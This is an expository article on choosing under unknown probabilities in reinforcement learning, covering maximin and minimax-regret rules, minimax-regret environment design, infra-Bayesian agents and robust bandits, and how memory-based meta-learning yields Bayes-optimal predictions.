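# Minimax-regret environment design and meta-learning as routes to implicitly robust policies

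## What can an agent aim for when it cannot assign probabilities to its environments?

Minimax-regret environment design and memory-based meta-learning are two ways of training a neural network to act well in environments that its designers cannot fully describe in advance. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Minimax-regret environment design automatically chooses training environments, favouring those where the network falls furthest short of what some other strategy could have achieved. Memory-based meta-learning trains the network on many tasks until it can adapt to a new one through its activations, with its weights fixed.

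Minimax-regret environment design and meta-learning both go back to an older problem in statistics and economics, which is how to choose when the outcome depends on the state of the world and the probabilities of those states are unknown. Several rules for such choices exist, the oldest from the eighteenth century. An agent that acts over many steps often cannot follow them exactly because the calculation is too large, so training is an interesting substitute.

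### Policies, levels and beliefs

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action, possibly at random. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird facing three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird does not know. "Always step on lever 3" is a policy, though a bad one, and so is "step on the lever with the best record two times in three, and otherwise on a random lever". Because a policy takes the whole history as input, it includes any learning the agent will do.

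The environment supplies the observations and the rewards. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, start from an environment that its developer has left unfinished, such as a maze in which the positions of the walls are free parameters. Fixing those parameters gives a level, one fully specified environment. Each level has a set of states, a rule for how actions move the system from state to state, a reward for each state, and a function that determines what the agent observes in each state. Where the observation reveals only part of the state, the level is partially observable, and the agent may be unable to tell which level it is in. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

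$$U_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here θ is the level, π the policy, r the reward at each step, T the last step and γ a discount factor, usually a little below 1. When the return is random, U is the expected return.

An agent that can say how likely each level is has a prior, a probability distribution over levels or hypotheses that it holds before any observation. The Bayes-optimal policy is then the one with the highest expected return when levels come up with those probabilities (there can be ties). Regret needs no prior. It is the return of the best policy for a given level minus the return of the policy actually used there:

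$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi)$$

Regret is never negative, and it is a demanding standard because it compares the agent's policy with one chosen by someone who already knew the level.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which probabilities can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Knightian uncertainty now means that the agent assigns no probabilities, not that it assigns them with low confidence. An agent can also have partial knowledge of the probabilities. For example, if an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, a person who knows only that at most 25 are red can rule out every probability of drawing red above one quarter but has no reason to prefer any of the remaining values. A credal set represents this kind of belief, in which no single distribution can be justified. It is a closed convex set of probability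 distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its limits (here zero and one quarter), and "convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member.

An agent can start from a prior and let the evidence correct it if the true environment is among its hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning and decision in which hypotheses are sets of distributions, each set valued by its worst member), uses coin flips to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose the learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After each flip, it estimates the probability of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. If the real sequence strictly alternates heads and tails, the estimate settles at one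 half, which misses the pattern but is serviceable. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that just occurred, which will not appear at all in the next run. More data does not help, because the runs keep getting longer. The same introduction argues that an agent in the real world is always in an unrealizable setting, because the world is computationally more complex than the agent and no agent can hold an exact model of something more complex than itself.

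### Three rules and one payoff table

Suppose an agent must commit to one of three policies, A, B or C, in an environment with two levels, and it cannot tell from its observations which level it is in. The table gives each policy's return and the resulting regret. The best available return is 1.0 in level 1 and 0.4 in level 2.

| Policy | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 | Lowest return | Average return | Regret, level 1 | Regret, level 2 | Largest regret |
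|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The assumption about observations matters here. If the agent could identify the level from an early observation, it could act as B does in level 1 and as A does in level 2, and that combined policy would have no regret.

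The oldest rule is to assign every level the same probability and maximise the average return. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces it to a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the table, this rule selects B, which averages 0.5, compared with 0.475 for C.

Maximin expected value, or maximin for short, does without probabilities over levels. It picks the policy whose lowest expected return over the admissible environments is highest:

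$$\max_\pi \min_\theta U_\theta(\pi)$$

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who called it minimax because he worked with losses. In his 1950 treatise, quoted in *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019), Wald recommends the rule when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Here it selects A, which returns 0.4 whatever happens.

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest:

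$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

Minimax regret is usually attributed to Leonard Savage's 1951 article on Wald's theory, though Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans (1948). The rule selects C, which is not the best policy in either level but is always within 0.35 of the best. As Manski notes, maximin and minimax regret coincide when the best achievable return is the same in every state. They differ here because the best achievable return is much higher in level 1 than in level 2. Maximin selects a policy for its return in level 2 and forgoes the 1.0 available in level 1, whereas minimax regret counts that forgone return against the policy.

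So three reasonable-sounding rules lead to three different choices from the same six-number table, even though the arithmetic is correct in each case.

### What goes wrong with each rule

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation research memorandum republished as a book chapter in 1954, compares the rules against ten axioms that one might want a rule to satisfy. Uniform averaging, maximin and minimax regret each violate exactly one axiom, which is different for each rule.

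Uniform averaging depends on how one counts the levels. If we split level 2 into two copies with identical payoffs, each of the three levels has probability one third. B's average return drops to 0.333, A's stays at 0.4, and C's is the highest at 0.417. If we split level 2 into three copies instead, A has the highest average, with 0.4 against 0.3875 for C and 0.25 for B. The ranking changes even though we have only described the same world differently. This is a problem for anyone who trains a policy on uniformly random parameter settings, since many settings may produce effectively the same maze, and the programmer who chose the parameters has then unintentionally chosen a prior. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because duplicating a level doesn't change any minimum or maximum.

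Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much. His proof starts with two options over two states, with payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the agent has no reason to think either state more probable, the options are equally good. Copying the second state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which are still equally good if copying makes no difference. Now suppose there is a third option, (2, 2, 1). It is (1, 2, 2) with two states swapped, so it must be as good as both existing options. But it is better than (2, 1, 1) in the middle state and the same in the others. We therefore have to reject at least one of five assumptions: indifference to copying, the symmetry of the states, transitivity, the principle that a new option doesn't change the ranking of the old ones, or the principle that an option is better if it is better in some state and worse in none. Gustafsson would reject indifference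 to copying. Maximin keeps it and gives up the last principle, because it ranks policies with the same worst case equally. Minimax regret gives up both the last principle and the one about new options.

The complaint against maximin is that it is too pessimistic. If the return of B in level 1 rose from 1.0 to a million, the rule would still select A. A bonus of 0.5 in level 2, paid whichever policy the agent follows, gives no reason to prefer one policy to another, but it changes the lowest returns to 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.65 for C, so maximin switches to C. Indifference to such bonuses is the condition on Milnor's list that maximin breaks. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and warned that it could leave an agent behaving as if ignorant however much evidence it received. Manski confirms this for a doctor choosing between two treatments on the basis of a randomised trial. Under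 maximin the trial data never affect the choice, while minimax regret in common cases comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

The same weakness appears in mazes. If we add a third level in which no path leads to the goal, every policy returns 0 there. The lowest return of A, B and C is then 0, so maximin can no longer choose between them. Their regrets in the new level are also 0, because no policy could have done better, so the minimax-regret choice is still C. Dennis and colleagues describe the effect in training, where an adversary that only minimises the return has an incentive to build unsolvable mazes.

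How pessimistic maximin is depends on the agent's credal set, the set of probability distributions it considers possible. If the agent knows that level 1 has a probability of at least 0.4, the lowest expected return is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.44 for C, so maximin now selects C. If the probability is at least 0.5, it selects B. If the credal set contains only one distribution, maximin is the same as maximizing expected return under an ordinary prior.

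The minimax-regret choice can depend on options that the rule does not choose. If policy A, which was not chosen, is removed from the table, the best available return in level 2 falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The largest regret is then 0.3 for B and 0.35 for C, so the choice moves from C to B. Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954 and thought it very serious, because an option that nobody wants should not affect the choice among the others. Economists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) contains the stronger result that any option that is best in some state can become the minimax-regret choice if a suitable new option is added. For example, adding a policy D to the table with returns of 0 in level 1 and 1.0 in level 2 makes A the choice, because the largest regrets become 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.7 for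 C and 1.0 for D.

Defenders of minimax regret have two answers. First, Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that whether a decision rule satisfies an axiom like this one is no test of the rule unless we consider the context of the decision. Manski adds that violating the axiom does no demonstrable harm, because when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Second, defenders can say exactly when the menu matters. The axioms for minimax regret in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) include a weaker condition, under which adding options cannot reorder the old ones if, in each state, at least one old option is still among the best. Adding A has an effect only because A is the sole best policy in level 2, so regret there is measured against it.

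These answers address the charge of irrationality better than the worry about manipulation, since whoever controls the menu of options can still steer the choice. In reinforcement learning the menu is in principle every possible policy, so nobody can add to it. But a training method that has to estimate the best achievable return from a weaker stand-in for the optimal policy has in effect chosen a menu.

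### Randomising

A policy may act at random, so the agent need not settle for A, B or C outright. Suppose it follows C with probability p and B otherwise. Its expected regret is 0.35p in level 1. In level 2 it is 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 − 0.3p. Raising p makes level 1 worse and level 2 better, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 8/13:

$$0.35 \times \tfrac{8}{13} = 0.4 - 0.3 \times \tfrac{8}{13} \approx 0.215$$

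C alone had a worst regret of 0.35. Mixing B and C lowers this because they do badly in different levels. Mixing A with B also lowers it, but only to 0.24, and no mixture of the three gets below 0.215. Finding the mixture with the lowest worst regret is equivalent to finding a certain prior over the two levels. Maximin gains nothing from randomising here, since no policy returns more than 0.4 in level 2 and A already guarantees that much. Uniform averaging never gains from it, because a mixture's average return lies between those of the policies in it.

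The regret of 0.215 is an average over the agent's coin toss, and it holds only if the level does not depend on the result. If an opponent picked the level after seeing the result, the agent's regret would be 0.35 whenever it drew C and 0.4 whenever it drew B, or about 0.37 on average, and it would do better to follow C every time. The best mixture also still depends on the menu, since removing A lowers the probability of C from 8/13 to 6/13.

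### From calculation to training

With three policies and two levels, these calculations are easy to do by hand. But a policy for a real task specifies an action for every history the agent might encounter, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so exact worst-case reasoning soon requires too much computation.

Dennis and colleagues observe that each of the three rules corresponds to a training scheme. Training on levels drawn from a uniform distribution corresponds to Laplace's rule. Training against an adversary corresponds to Wald's rule if the adversary picks the levels where the current policy gets the least reward, and to Savage's if it picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest. In all three cases, training adjusts the network's weights in response to the selected levels, so any robustness comes from how the levels were selected and not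 from the network deliberating about levels or worst cases.

Amortized inference means doing most of the computation for inference during training, so that a single pass through a network later yields the answer. In its established, Bayesian use, a network learns to act as if it had updated a prior, without computing the updated distribution. Can training do the same for the worst case, and produce a policy that is robust over a set of possible environments even though the agent never calculates which one is worst?

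## What does an infra-Bayesian agent compute, and how costly is it?

Infra-Bayesianism describes the explicit calculation that such training would replace. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in 2020. It now has a small working implementation, bounds on how fast an agent can learn, and results on when the learning is computationally feasible.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

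Like the complexity of the world, the presence of other agents undermines realizability. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give the example of Alice and Bob, who play a known game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's hypotheses exclude her actual opponent. Enlarging H may not help, because a strategy that learns to play well against the larger class may again fall outside it. Finding a natural class that contains its own learners is called the grain of truth problem, which is still open in general.

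Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, "every second observation is a 0" is an acceptable hypothesis even though it doesn't constrain the other observations. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but not how the people in the house behave, because their behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them before. A hypothesis for this robot gives exact probabilities for the objects and a set of possible distributions for the people. The true environment then only has to satisfy the constraints of some hypothesis, which is a much weaker assumption than realizability.

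### Two layers of belief

An option's value under a hypothesis is its lower expectation, the expected return under the worst distribution in the credal set:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

Here Ψ is the credal set, μ one of its distributions, and f the return for each possible outcome.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A bet pays $100 if the chosen colour is drawn. People usually value red and black equally within each urn but pay less for bets on urn II. No prior can explain this, because under any prior the values of the red and black bets on one urn add up to $100, so two equally valued bets must be worth $50 each. If an agent instead believes only that the probability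 of drawing red from urn II lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the lower expectation of either bet is $40, compared with $50 for urn I.

An infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, each of which is a credal set. Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.4, another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent considers them equally likely. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, so its overall value is 0.4. If the agent had no grounds for weighting the hypotheses, it would merge them into one set, and the value would fall to 0.2. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the weighted combination a classical mixture and the unweighted one a Knightian mixture. An agent can nest one inside the other,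 so it can use probabilities wherever it has them.

### Learning without abandoning the plan

Specifying how such an agent should learn is harder. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and then taking the worst case again, can make the agent abandon a plan it was right to adopt.

One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1 immediately. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black, winning 1 if the bet is right. Let q be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so that the probability of yellow is 2/3 − q.

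Before the draw, the agent can compare two plans. "Bet black if not yellow" wins on black or yellow, so its value is q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 whatever q is. "Bet red if not yellow" wins on red or yellow, which has probability 1 − q and could be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet black if the ball is not yellow.

Now suppose that the ball is not yellow and the agent updates each distribution separately. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which is between 1/3 and 1. The probability of black becomes q/(1/3 + q), which is between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case red is worth 1/3 and black is worth nothing, so the agent switches to red, even though its original plan already accounted for this observation. Because the switch is predictable, the agent is in effect following a plan that guarantees only 1/3, when its original plan guaranteed 2/3.

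adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, identifies two faults in this way of updating. It discards the information about which distributions predicted the observation well. In the urn, "not yellow" was certain if q = 2/3 and had a probability of only 1/3 if q = 0, but after separate updates the two distributions count equally. It also violates dynamic consistency, the property that an agent still wants to follow the plan it chose beforehand. adamShimi illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert who can get a lift only from a driver who is good at reading people and wants payment on arrival. A traveller who decides afresh at each step will not pay once in town. The driver can tell, and leaves the traveller in the desert.

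The infra-Bayesian repair attaches two numbers to each distribution. The result is an affine measure, or a-measure, written (λμ, b). It values a return function f as

$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

The scale λ records how much weight the distribution has, and the offset b records value from branches that observation has ruled out. A set of a-measures that meets certain technical conditions is an infradistribution, and its lower expectation is the lowest value that any of its members gives. When the agent makes an observation, each a-measure changes as follows:

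$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

L equals 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and g is the agent's return along each history. The update keeps the part of the distribution that agrees with the observation, without rescaling it to a total probability of 1. It then adds the agent's expected return over the excluded histories to the offset.

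In the urn, λ starts at 1 and b at 0. After "not yellow", the remaining measure has 1/3 on red and q on black, and the offset is 2/3 − q, the value of the lost chance of a yellow ball. Black is now worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3, and red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q), which is 1/3 at worst. These are the values from before the draw, so the agent still bets black. The scale alone would not have been enough, as the comparison shows:

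| Values after "not yellow" | Red, worst case | Black, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update each distribution separately | 1/3 | 0 | Red |
| Keep the scale, drop the offset | 1/3 | 0 | Red |
| Keep the scale and the offset | 1/3 | 2/3 | Black |

The last step rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has value 1. Both conditions already hold in the urn example. If there is only one a-measure, the offset adds the same constant to every option and the rescaling removes it, leaving Bayes' rule.

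A drawback of this consistency is that two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can bet differently because of a prize that neither can still win. If we take away the prize for yellow, for example, the offset is always 0 and the agent bets red, both in advance and after the draw. A Bayesian posterior never depends on rewards in this way. The infra-Bayesian agent also has to know what it would have earned in histories that did not happen, which may depend on what it would have done there. As adamShimi points out, the update rule does not specify how to calculate those earnings.

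### The first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between steps. At each step it computes the lower expectation of every policy on a finite list, follows the best one, and updates its a-measures.

The program needs to store only the extreme points of an infradistribution. The lowest value always occurs at one of them, much as a linear function on a polygon is lowest at a corner, and the update never creates new ones. In the urn, q = 0 and q = 2/3 would be enough. As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options (arms) with unknown payoffs. The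 two agents behaved identically.

The next test was a bandit in which each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and an unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities again at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, whereas minimax regret would randomise between the arms. At worst, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent averages 0.3 less per step than the better arm would give. A Bayesian agent whose prior is certain of 0.7 and 0.4 plays arm 1, and averages 0.5 less than the better arm if the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

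That Bayesian agent is a weak baseline, however. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose arm 2, which averages 0.6 against arm 1's 0.5. Their agent also keeps playing arm 2 however often arm 1 gives a higher reward. They defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive in order to exploit the agent later. Savage criticised maximin for the same behaviour, although here it comes from the hypothesis, under which the past is no guide to the next step.

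Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box always contains $1, and the agent may take both. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α. The expected reward is

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1) + 1-\alpha\,] + 1 - p$$

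This rises with p when α is above 0.55, so the agent should leave the transparent box if the predictor is good enough, and the agent did so. The infra-Bayesian framework can represent such cases because the set of a-measures can depend on the policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the environment responds only to actions. But the agent was given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. Any agent that compared whole policies with this formula would have done the same.

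The trap bandit is the only one of these tests in which the agent has both Knightian uncertainty and something to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world these are the only rewards, but in a risky world the arm that gives the reward more often is also a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives the reward more often but, unlike the Bayesian agents, has no prior over whether the world is risky.

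| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent switches away from an arm that pays out often, because frequent payouts suggest that it is the better-paying arm, which in the worst case is the trap. This protects the agent in risky worlds as well as a correct prior would, but it also switches in safe worlds, where this has no benefit. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to its regret, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

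The regret figures for risky worlds imply that one pull of the trap loses 9.6 on average, which corresponds to a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Given those numbers, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid the trap if it gave the risky world a probability above about 4%. The agent that failed started with a probability of 1%, when the true probability was 99%. Infra-Bayesianism gives a guarantee against errors of this size, but a moderately cautious prior would also have prevented the damage.

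Aryal and colleagues report that the implementation covers only small hypothesis sets, finite outcomes and single-step decisions, and that its regret is linear, growing in proportion to the number of steps. In the bandit with interval probabilities, the agent can lose 0.3 at every step forever.

### Robust bandits

Linear regret is unavoidable there if we compare the agent with someone who knows the true probabilities at each step. Kosoy therefore proposed a weaker standard for a class of problems she called imprecise bandits, which later papers call robust bandits.

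A robust bandit has a set of arms, a set of outcomes, a known reward r(x, y) for arm x and outcome y, and a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis h* is true, and the learner isn't told which. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the true credal set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary can take the whole history into account. If the learner knew the hypothesis, the best reward it could guarantee per round would be

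$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

The regret after T rounds is the shortfall from that guarantee:

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

This regret compares the learner with the maximin value rather than with the best policy for the actual environment, as in the previous section. By this measure, always playing arm 2 in the interval bandit has zero regret, since no policy can guarantee more than 0.4. The regret can be negative if the adversary does not choose the worst environment for the learner.

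Kosoy's example of a suitable problem is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. In a simplified version, residents drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, and the split between the two destinations varies unpredictably with the weather, the films on show and the light settings. A learner can estimate the total from experience but not the split, so it should find the settings that work best under the worst split.

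Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and acts on the most optimistic one, meaning the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly until the average outcome allows it to shrink the set substantially. The learner either gets the guaranteed reward or rules out many hypotheses. For problems in which linear equations define the credal sets, Kosoy proved that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore goes to zero, falling to about a tenth of its size with 100 times as many rounds.

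The bound also contains Z², where Z is the dimension of the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy later reduced this to Z with a method that imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions stray from the hypothesis's credal set. Total wealth is constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely, and this limits how long the predictions can be wrong. There is also a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the market overestimates rewards.

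Appel and Kosoy extended the square-root bound to robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, where the best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. They treat each policy for an episode as one arm. They measure regret against the maximin value because measuring it against the best choice in hindsight would, in some of these problems, make it grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They bound regret in terms of rounds of experience but did not address how much computation each round takes.

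### When the calculation is feasible

Kosoy and Pathak took up that question in October 2026. They identified a case in which a learner can achieve square-root regret in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball, the reward must be linear, and each hypothesis must constrain the average outcome y for arm x by equations of the form

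$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

The solution set of these equations must also not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball, because a small error in the estimated equations could then greatly change the set of permitted outcomes.

The learner does not know B, C or d. It maintains an ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen so far, and scores each arm by the worst outcome, with a penalty on outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. In effect, it assumes that the adversary probably can't do what it has not yet done. It plays the arm with the best score until the average outcome is clearly inconsistent with the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a bounded quantity, so the number of enlargements is proportional to the logarithm of T.

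Choosing the arm takes the most computation, because the agent must maximise over arms a score that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. The task is then a single maximisation with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints, which an existing algorithm can solve to high precision in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a regret bound of T to the power 2/3 with a simpler version of the method, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to the square root of T. No learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of that order.

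Small changes to this case make it NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

| Change to the tractable case | Problem used in the proof | What becomes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex, not a ball | MAX-CUT | Planning and learning |
| Arms form a polytope, such as a cube | MAX-CUT | Planning and learning |
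| The coefficients of y may depend linearly on the arm | CLIQUE | Planning and learning |
| Finite sets of arms and hypotheses with short descriptions, and a reward with products of arm and outcome | CLIQUE | Learning only |

MAX-CUT asks for the division of a network's nodes into two groups that separates the most linked pairs, and CLIQUE asks whether a network contains k nodes that are all linked to one another. The proof for a cube of arms shows how such a problem can hide inside a robust bandit. Take a network with a set E of links, and let an arm assign each node i a number x between −1 and 1. The hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the outcome for each link, at a small constant γ times the difference between the numbers at its ends. The adversary controls one further coordinate, which is the reward, and makes it as low as the outcome ball allows:

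$$v(x) = -\sqrt{1-\gamma^2\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}(x_i-x_j)^2}$$

The learner tries to maximize the sum, which is largest at a corner of the cube, where every node has the value 1 or −1. Such a corner divides the nodes into two groups. Each link between the groups adds 4 to the sum and the other links add nothing, so the best arm gives the division with the most links between the groups, called a maximum cut.

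This makes it hard to plan, meaning to find the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. Learning is at least as hard, because a fast learner could be used to plan quickly. To do this, one could run the learner against a simulated adversary that always returns a nearly worst outcome, then pick at random one of the arms the learner played. If the learner's average regret is small, that arm is probably close to the best.

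The simplex result may matter most in practice, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. It doesn't apply when there are only a few arms, since a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits runs quickly in that case, with regret that grows with the square root of the number of arms. But if each arm is a complete policy for a task with many steps, the number of arms is enormous. Hardness results like this one are about the hardest problems in a family, so they leave open whether a trained network could avoid the heavy computation on the problems it is given.

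A fast planner is not enough to make learning fast, as the last case in the table shows. Every arm and every hypothesis there corresponds to a set of k nodes, and the best arm for a hypothesis is the same set, so planning is trivial. The adversary shows the learner the same network in every round. If the network contains a clique of size k, this observation is consistent with the hypothesis for that clique, and the learner gets the full reward only when it plays a clique. A learner with low regret would therefore have to find one, and the planner does not help because the learner cannot tell from the observations which hypothesis to give it.

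## How does meta-training produce Bayes-optimal behaviour without explicit Bayesian calculation?

An exact Bayesian learner keeps a weight for every hypothesis and updates all of them after each observation. This is easy for a coin but intractable for most richer classes of hypotheses. Memory-based meta-learning can reach the same predictions without this calculation. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) explains this more by the data the network trains on than by the network itself.

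### The training loop

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task from a prior over tasks. For coin flips, this means drawing a bias, for example with all biases equally likely.
2. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
3. Generate a sequence from the task. At each step, the network gives a probability for every possible next observation and then sees the actual one.
4. Record the log loss at each step, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened.
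5. After a batch of sequences, adjust the weights to reduce the total loss.

After training, only the memory changes from step to step. A recurrent network's memory is a set of activations that it carries along the sequence. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can access the whole sequence so far.

The network sees the observations but never the task's parameters. Coins with very different biases can all produce heads, heads, tails, heads, and the network has to give the same prediction for all of them. Its best prediction depends on how often the next flip is heads in training sequences that start this way. If all biases are equally likely, one sequence in 20 starts with those four flips, and one in 30 starts with those four and then another head. The next flip is therefore heads in two thirds of these sequences, so the network's best prediction is 2/3. The Bayesian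 rule for a coin of unknown bias gives the same answer, (3 + 1)/(4 + 2). If the network predicted the observed frequency, 3/4, its average loss at this step would be about 0.025 bits higher.

Under a different prior, in which half of the training coins come up heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8, the best prediction after the same four flips would be about 0.76. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on each of the two priors and tested both on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the loss of the transformer trained on the two-bias prior was 2.293 bits lower than the other's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits for exact Bayesian predictors.

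### Why the optimum is Bayesian

Let P(τ) be the prior probability of task τ, and P(x | τ) the probability that this task produces the sequence x. The training sequences as a whole then follow the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,P(x\mid\tau)$$

The log loss depends on the sequence but not on the task behind it. If the network gives sequence x the probability q(x), its expected loss is therefore

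$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x)] = -\sum_x \xi(x)\log q(x) = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,q)$$

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, which no network can reduce. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical, so the loss is lowest when q = ξ. The divergence also splits into one term per step, and at each step the target is

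$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\tau,x_{<t})$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution, the average of the tasks' predictions weighted by how probable each task is given the observations so far. Training doesn't require computing those weights, because the sampled sequences already occur in the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as Bayes-filtered.

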